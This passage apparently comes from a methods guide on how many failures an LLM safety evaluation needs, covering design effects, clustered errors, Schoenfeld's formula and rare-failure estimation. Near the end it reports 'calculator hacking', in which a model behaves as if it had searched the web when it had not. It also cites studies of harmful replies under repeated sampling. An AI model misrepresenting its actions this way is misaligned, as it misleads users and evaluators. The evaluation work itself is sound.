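Conversations avoid this last problem because the evaluator sees every turn of the same conversation. With two conversations per prompt, the evaluator can check whether mixed difficulty explains a falling hazard by taking the prompts whose first conversation got past turn 4 and looking at turn 1 of the second conversation.

In the example with hard and easy prompts, 1,000 prompts would leave about 581 whose first conversation survived four turns. About 45 of their second conversations (7.8%) would fail at turn 1, the same rate as the pooled hazard at turn 5. If instead the prompts were all alike and conversations grew safer as they went on, about 93 would fail at turn 1, at the original 16% hazard. A test with one conversation per prompt can't distinguish the two explanations.

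The check requires the two conversations to be independent apart from sharing a prompt. Running them on different days would help.

### What a repeated conversation is worth

For estimating an overall failure rate, repeats are worth less than their number suggests. The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within groups increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

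Here m is the number of conversations per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same prompt. ρ is 0 if all prompts are equally risky and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never fails. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would give an equally precise estimate.

The delayed-reward study had 84,540 trajectories from eight models in 64 conditions, or about 165 per cell. If the within-cell correlation ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 164 × 0.05 = 9.2, so the trajectories would be equivalent to about 9,200 independent ones. Standard errors would be about three times as large as if all the trajectories were independent. More repeats would hardly help, because each cell is already equivalent to about 18 independent trajectories and can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20.

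The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and measured correlations are often far higher. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran questions from two agent tests up to 64 times each. They found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. At a correlation of 0.5, 165 runs of the same prompt give about as much information as two independent runs.

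Rare failures usually have a lower ρ, but the correction can still be large. If all 15 of GPT-4o-mini's labelled failures had come from one of its 64 conditions, ρ would be only 0.09, but the design effect would be about 16. The 15 failures would then count as roughly one independent failure, because they would show only that one condition was risky.

This correction treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that an evaluator who cares only about the questions in the test needs to account only for the variation between repeated answers. A company that checks 64 fixed scripts before each release is in that position. But for most claims about a model's safety, the prompts stand for many others that users might write.

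### Repeats or new prompts

With n prompts and m conversations per prompt, the variance of the overall failure rate is

variance = B/n + W/(nm)

B is the variance of the failure rate between prompts, and W is the average variance between conversations with the same prompt. If the total number of conversations is fixed, the W term is fixed too, and only more prompts can reduce the B term. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and B five times W, where running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

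(The same paper also gives a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs and ignores ρ. With 64 runs per question and a ρ of 0.5, the result would be 5.7 times too small.)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeated answers reduce the variance of a model's average score. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, answering each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and answering each four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, whereas each doubling of the number of questions halves it.

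Repeating prompts is better than adding new ones when the question is about what happens within a prompt, such as whether the hazard changes over the turns or which prompts are dangerous. It also makes sense when the evaluator has run out of suitable prompts. A reasonable compromise is to run most prompts once or twice and a random subset many times. The subset gives an estimate of ρ, and the rest keep the estimate of the overall rate precise.

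### Error bars that count prompts

The design effect is convenient for planning, but the analysis can use the observed results directly. Suppose ten prompts, each run ten times, produce 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 10 failures. The failure rate is 20%. Treating the 100 conversations as independent gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4.0 percentage points.

A clustered standard error uses each prompt's total deviation from the overall failure rate. At a 20% rate, each prompt would have two failures in its ten conversations, so the deviations are −2 for five prompts, −1 for two, and 0, 4 and 8 for the other three. Their squares add up to 102, so the standard error is √102/100, or 10.1 percentage points. The 100 conversations give about as much precision as 16 independent ones.

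Miller applied the same method to tests with groups of related questions. The clustered standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H.

Another method is a bootstrap over prompts. The evaluator draws ten prompts at random with replacement from the original ten, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the conversations for each prompt drawn. Recomputing the estimate for thousands of these draws shows how much it varies. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a function for this, and Zhao's intervals come from 1,000 resamples of whole task families. The bootstrap is especially useful for survival curves and restricted means, which have no simple clustered formula.

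Ten prompts are too few for either method to be reliable. Bowyer and colleagues warn that clustered standard errors also depend on the central limit theorem and can fail in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

Frailty models do something similar for hazards. They give each prompt j a multiplier u:

hazard of prompt j at turn t = u(j) × h₀(t)

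The multipliers average 1 and have variance θ, which is estimated along with the baseline hazard h₀. *Bayesian frailty modeling of correlated survival data with application to under-five mortality* uses this approach with a gamma distribution for u. With that distribution, the pooled hazard is approximately h₀(t) / (1 + θH₀(t)), where H₀(t) is the sum of the baseline hazards so far. If the baseline is a constant 10% per turn and θ is 2, the pooled hazard falls to about 5% after five turns.

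The software will usually estimate θ even from one conversation per prompt, but the estimate then comes only from the bend in the pooled hazard and depends on the shape assumed for h₀. Running several conversations per prompt provides separate evidence about θ.

### The same prompts for every model

Giving two models the same prompts removes much of the variation between prompts from the comparison. If one prompt is unusually hard, both models tend to fail on it, and the difference between them changes little. The variance of the difference between their failure rates is

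Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

With different prompts, the covariance is zero. If the two models' results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, using the same prompts halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example with these values gives a reduction of a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

The table applies this to two models that behave identically on the hard and easy prompts described at the start of the section. Each model has 100 prompts and conversations of up to five turns. The figures are standard errors, in percentage points, for the difference between the two models' failure rates by turn 5.

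| | One conversation per prompt | Ten per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Same prompts | 4.8 | 1.5 |

Running ten times as many conversations reduces the error by only a quarter when the models are tested on different prompts, but by more than two thirds when they are tested on the same ones. Using the same prompts cancels out the variation between prompts, so most of the remaining error comes from variation between repeated conversations, which more repeats reduce. Real models fail most often on somewhat different prompts, so the gain will usually be smaller than in this example.

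Wang found the same pattern on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. If two models near 50% accuracy answer different problems, once each, their scores need to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Giving both models the same problems, or averaging repeated answers, lowers this to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

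## How many failures a comparison of two models needs

The precision of a comparison between two models depends mainly on the smaller of their failure counts. The precision formulas assume that conversations are independent, so an evaluator who repeats prompts has to multiply the required failure counts by the design effect.

### The smaller count limits the precision

A failure count d has a relative standard error of about 1/√d. A small relative error in a number is almost the same as an absolute error in its natural logarithm, so the variance of log d is about 1/d. The evaluator knows the number of conversations exactly, and it adds no variance. On the log scale the ratio of two failure rates becomes a difference, and the variances of two independent counts add up:

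Var(log rate ratio) ≈ 1/d₁ + 1/d₂

To get a 95% interval, the evaluator divides and multiplies the estimated ratio by exp(1.96 × √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂)). The table gives this factor for two cases.

| Failures of the more reliable model | Factor if the other model has unlimited failures | Factor if the other model has the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
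| 100 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With five failures from the more reliable model, the interval extends at least a factor of 2.4 each way, however many failures the other model has. (With no failures at all, 1/d is infinite and the formula gives no interval.)

In the delayed-reward test, Bogdanov and colleagues labelled 15 failures for GPT-4o-mini and 4,545 for Gemini. If both models had the same number of trajectories, Gemini's failure rate was about 300 times GPT-4o-mini's, with a 95% interval from 180 to 500, or a factor of about 1.7 either way. Gemini's count contributes only 0.3% of the variance of the log ratio, so more Gemini failures would barely narrow the interval. Doubling GPT-4o-mini's count to 30 would reduce the factor to 1.4.

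Suppose a third model had eight failures in the same number of trajectories. GPT-4o-mini's rate would be 1.9 times as high, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.4. Two equally reliable models would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 about 21% of the time. Fifteen failures are therefore too few to rank GPT-4o-mini against a model of similar quality, though they are plenty for the comparison with Gemini.

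The assumption that both models had the same number of trajectories also matters. If Gemini had 19,200 and GPT-4o-mini about 9,300, as the separate Gemini study suggests, the ratio would be about 150, which is outside the interval.

### Schoenfeld's formula

To plan a comparison, an evaluator works in reverse, choosing the difference worth detecting and then calculating the number of failures needed to detect it. In 1983, David Schoenfeld published the standard formula for this calculation in survival studies.

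Suppose that two models have D failures in total and that a share p of the conversations is with the first model. If the hazards are equal, the failures split in the same proportions, into pD and (1 − p)D. Adding the reciprocals gives the variance of the log hazard ratio:

1/(pD) + 1/((1 − p)D) = 1/(p(1 − p)D)

With equal numbers of conversations, this is 4/D. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives the formula from this variance. An estimated log ratio is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out. That probability of detecting a real difference is the power of the test. Setting the true log ratio equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for D gives

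D = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p(1 − p) × (log HR)²)

HR is the hazard ratio to be detected. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. The last column of the table assumes the more reliable model fails in 1% of its conversations.

| Hazard ratio | Total failures, 80% power | Total failures, 90% power | Conversations per model, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 35 | 680 |
| 2 | 66 | 88 | 2,200 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 256 | 7,600 |
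| 1.25 | 631 | 845 | 28,000 |

The evaluator calculates how many conversations are needed by dividing the required number of failures by the average share of conversations that fail. If the two models fail in 1% and 2% of conversations, the average is 1.5%, so 66 failures require 4,400 conversations, or 2,200 per model. *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) uses the same calculation for a heart failure trial. *A sample size planning approach* also uses it, but divides by 1 minus the censored share, which is the share with no observed failure.

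Simulations in *Sample-size calculations for the Cox proportional hazards regression model with nonbinary covariates* (2000) confirm that censored observations do not increase the power of the test once D is fixed.

### What the formula assumes

NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* lists its assumptions: a constant hazard ratio, censoring unrelated to risk, an allocation fixed in advance, and an event probability that applies to the planned study. It also warns that when the hazard ratio is near 1, small changes in it greatly change the result. An evaluator who plans for a ratio of 1.5 when the true ratio is 1.25 collects fewer than a third of the failures needed.

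The hazard ratio may well change over the turns, because hard prompts leave the weaker model's at-risk set first. The log-rank test, the usual test for a difference between survival curves, then loses power and can miss a difference between curves that cross. *An approach to trial design and analysis* examines a joint test designed for changing hazard ratios. When the ratio is constant, the joint test needs about 20% more events than the log-rank test, for example 613 instead of 509 to detect a ratio of 0.75 with 90% power. The extra events seem worth collecting when the evaluator has no earlier data on the models' hazards.

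The formula also uses the variance that would apply if the models were equally reliable, as *Asymptotic validity of Schoenfeld’s sample size formula* (2026) points out about the classical derivation. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) derives the same formula differently, using the approximations that the risk is small to moderate and that it is similar in both groups. The second approximation cannot hold exactly when one hazard is twice the other. Of 66 failures, about 22 would then come from one model and 44 from the other, so the variance is 1/22 + 1/44 = 0.068 instead of 4/66 = 0.061, and the power of a test based on the interval falls from 80% to about 76%.

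### Unequal numbers of conversations

This error is small when the two models have equal numbers of conversations, but it grows when one has far more. The formula gives the same D whichever model has more, although it matters a lot which one does. The table shows the actual power after collecting the number of failures the formula requires, when the true failure rates are 1% and 2%.

| Share of conversations with the more reliable model | Failures required by the formula | Total conversations | Approximate power |
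|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 182 | 9,600 | 55% |
| 25% | 88 | 5,000 | 62% |
| 50% | 66 | 4,400 | 76% |
| 75% | 88 | 7,000 | 89% |
| 90% | 182 | 16,500 | 95% |

In the first row, the more reliable model contributes only about ten of the 182 failures, and those ten determine the precision of the comparison. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference from observational data* (2026) found the same pattern using data from a colon cancer trial in which treatment lowered the death rate. Sample sizes from the formula gave less power than the target when a third of the patients were treated and more when two thirds were.

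An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore give the more reliable model somewhat more conversations. At failure rates of 1% and 2%, the best split is about 59 to 41, but it requires only 3% fewer conversations in total than an equal split. Equal numbers are usually good enough, and they make it easier to give both models the same prompts.

Researchers in observational studies often can't choose the relative sizes of the groups. *Sodium channel-inhibiting drugs and cancer survival* is a protocol for comparing 686 cancer patients who took certain drugs with 13,003 who did not. With groups in this 19 to 1 proportion, detecting a hazard ratio of 1.42 with 80% power takes 1,344 deaths, compared with 256 for equal groups. The protocol cites Schoenfeld's caution that the calculation may be unreliable when the groups were not randomly assigned and differ greatly in their covariates. The same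 caution applies to comparing two models whose users asked them different questions.

### Thirty-six pairs of models

Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally reliable and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would show a significant difference by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so the evaluator tests each pair at the 0.14% level instead. This raises the value 1.96 in Schoenfeld's formula to 3.20, and the number of failures needed to detect a hazard ratio of 2 from 66 to 136 per pair.

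Comparing all nine models takes fewer than 36 times 136 failures, because each model's conversations are used in eight comparisons. With an average of 68 failures per model, about 610 would be enough in total. But some models may have too few failures even when the average is high enough. If the two most reliable models have ten failures each, the evaluator can't rank them against each other, even if the other seven have hundreds.

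Choosing the comparisons beforehand reduces the correction for multiple tests. An evaluator who only wants to know whether each of eight new models differs from the current one runs eight tests, and the requirement falls to 107 failures per pair.

### Running each model until it has failed often enough

When one model is much more reliable than the other, equal numbers of conversations give very unequal numbers of failures. The alternative is to set the number of failures in advance and run each model until it reaches that number. J. B. S. Haldane described this design, called inverse sampling, in 1945. If the r-th failure comes in conversation n, *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) gives the estimated failure rate as (r − 1)/n. The simpler r/n is slightly too high on average because the last conversation is always a failure.

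The main advantage of sampling until a fixed number of failures, r, is that the precision is known whatever the failure rate. According to *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008), the mean squared error divided by the square of the true rate stays below 1/(r − 2). With 50 failures, the typical relative error is therefore at most 1/√48, or about 14%.

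*Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives a stricter guarantee. For the estimate to be within a fraction β of the true rate with 95% probability, the evaluator continues until the number of failures exceeds

(1 + β) × ln(40) / ((1 + β) × ln(1 + β) − β)

Guaranteeing an error of at most 50% requires 52 failures, and guaranteeing at most 20% requires 236. The usual normal approximation gives only 16 and 97. The guarantee requires more failures because it holds for every failure rate without any approximation.

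The number of conversations needed is harder to predict. At GPT-4o-mini's estimated failure rate of 0.14%, reaching 50 failures takes about 35,000 conversations on average, but could easily take anywhere from 26,000 to 45,000. Gemini, at 24%, would need about 210. A very reliable model might never reach 50 failures, so the design needs a maximum number of conversations. The 2019 paper's truncated version makes such a limit workable because it only requires the estimate to be close to the true rate in either relative or absolute terms.

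Gemini's 210 conversations would also cover each of the 64 conditions only about three times. To keep the prompts the same for both models, the evaluator can run each model through the whole prompt set in rounds and stop it only at the end of a round. *Estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms with guaranteed accuracy* (2025) presents a two-stage procedure that controls both the error of the ratio and the proportion between the two sample sizes.

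Both models also need the same horizon, and a longer one produces more failures per conversation. If the hazard is 0.5% at every turn, a model fails in 2.5% of five-turn conversations and 9.5% of 20-turn ones. Either way, it takes about 10,000 turns at risk to observe 50 failures, so an evaluator who uses longer conversations needs fewer of them but still has to generate and label about as many replies.

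### Showing that a new model is no worse

A company that replaces a model often wants to show that the new one is at least as safe. Finding no significant difference does not show this. If one model fails 15 times and the other fails 8 times, the difference is not significant, but the first model's true failure rate might be more than four times the second's.

A non-inferiority test deals with this by setting a margin in advance, such as 1.5. The new model passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for its hazard ratio is below the margin. With 50 failures for each model, the interval runs from 0.68 to 1.48, so the new model would just pass.

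An evaluator cannot plan on passing with exactly equal counts. If the two models have the same true failure rate, an 80% chance of passing takes as many failures as detecting a ratio equal to the margin, or 191 in total for a margin of 1.5 and 66 for a margin of 2. Showing that two good models are about equally safe can therefore take more failures than showing that one of them is much better than a poor model.

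When both models fail very rarely, a margin on the ratio of their failure rates is hard to meet and may not matter much to users. Requiring the new model's failure rate to be at most 0.1% may make more sense. 3,000 independent conversations without a failure would show this with 95% confidence.

### Harder prompts and more attempts

Harder prompts produce more failures from the same number of conversations, but they also change what the test measures. Two models whose failure rates differ by a factor of three on attack prompts may have the same rate on ordinary prompts, or the order may reverse.

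In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well two kinds of prompt predict a model's behaviour after release. They took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. The baseline was OpenAI's existing tests, built from user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. For types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample was right in 92% of cases and the baseline in 54%, barely better than chance.

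These percentages are based on at most 27 cases, because the difficult prompts covered nine types of misbehaviour and there were three releases. Counts of 12 out of 13 and 7 out of 13 would match the two percentages.

Forecasts based on representative prompts were also inexact, generally falling within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real product, so a larger sample would not have removed it.

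Making more attempts per prompt also changes what a comparison measures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Based only on their most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests (about five) harmfully. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Llama had the lower share up to about 1,000 replies and the higher share after that. Both rankings are valid, since the first describes a user who asks a few times and the second describes a user who keeps trying.

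The definition of failure has a similar effect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 replies per model. The ratios between the models' failure rates changed when the definition also covered gibberish or replies that were not refusals. An evaluator who widens the definition to collect more failures should therefore also report the count under the narrower definition.

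### Estimating failures too rare to count

Some failures are too rare to count in a test of practical size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A test of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the rates of such failures from more frequent events.

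Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a larger one. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that a reply shows the behaviour. The model's token probabilities make p measurable even when it is far below 1%. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

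Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduces the size of the negative exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. Under the method, each further tenfold increase would reduce it by a third again, to 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 1.7%.

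Jones and colleagues tested how well results from 100 to 1,000 prompts could forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

That accuracy is useful for an early warning but not for ranking two similar models. One of the paper's experiments used the forecasts to decide which of two Claude models would write more effective attack prompts for a fixed cost. The choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. It was correct 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. The method also concerns the worst prompts instead of the average failure rate, relies on only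 ten of them, and assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

Angell and colleagues estimate the failure rate for a given prompt by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. If 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate is

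(100/500) × (1/2,000) = 1 in 10,000

The method can estimate rates of about this size with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct counting needs. In practice the weights are unequal, and a few replies with large weights can largely determine the result.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares a model before and after safety training. In its main example, 2,000 runs of each version usually give no failures, and telling the two apart by direct counting takes a few hundred thousand runs. The method reverses the change that training made to the model's token probabilities and continues in that direction past the original model until failures are common. One batch of 1,024 runs with 124 failures then gives the failure rate at that point and the slope for extrapolating back to the two real versions.

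Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured by direct counting. Some direct counts contained as few as five failures, so part of the disagreement could come from errors in the directly measured rates. The two largest errors were an estimate about eight times too low and one five times too high. All the tests used short pieces of code written by versions of one model, Qwen3-8B.

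Both importance sampling and ALE need the token probabilities of the model under test, and importance sampling also needs the model's activations. Developers can use these methods on their own models, but an outside evaluator comparing commercial chatbots usually can't.

### Minimums by purpose

The number of failures a comparison needs depends on its purpose. An upper limit on a failure rate can be calculated with no failures, while detecting a 25% difference between two models takes more than 600. The table gives approximate minimums, assuming independent conversations and, for detecting differences, 80% power.

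| Purpose | Approximate minimum |
|---|---|
| Upper limit on one model's failure rate | No failures, in 3,000 conversations for a limit of 0.1% or 300 for 1% |
| Ranking two models | 10 and 30 failures if one fails three times as often, 25 and 50 if twice, 80 and 120 if 1.5 times |
| Estimating the ratio between two models | 50 failures per model for an interval of a factor of 1.5 each way, 155 for a factor of 1.25 |
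| Hazard shape | 66 failures to detect a hazard that doubles halfway through, 131 per model to show that it doubles in one and stays level in another |
| Regression | 10 to 20 failures per parameter, counted within a single model if the parameter describes that model |

The row on hazard shape uses Schoenfeld's formula with the two halves of the conversation in place of the two models. Comparing the shapes of two hazards, meaning when the models fail rather than how often, takes four times as many failures in total, because the evaluator has to estimate four rates instead of two and the effect is a ratio of ratios.

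The regression row uses the events-per-variable rule, which is only a rough guide. A study can still include a model with fewer failures than its row requires, reporting the model's counts and an exact interval instead of a rank or a ratio.

### Counts to report

Readers can check whether a comparison meets these minimums only if they have the counts. For each model, a study should print:

- the conversations started, and those discarded, with the reasons
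- the distinct prompts, the runs per prompt, and the prompts shared with each other model
- the failures, under every definition that the evaluator tried
- the conversations at risk and the failures at each turn, up to a common horizon
- the conversations that ended early without a failure, by reason

The study should also state how many comparisons the evaluator made and the rule for stopping data collection. With nine models and eight turns, the turn-by-turn counts fit in a table of nine rows and 16 columns. From that table, a reader can recalculate every hazard, survival curve and restricted mean, and estimate the hazard ratio between any two models.
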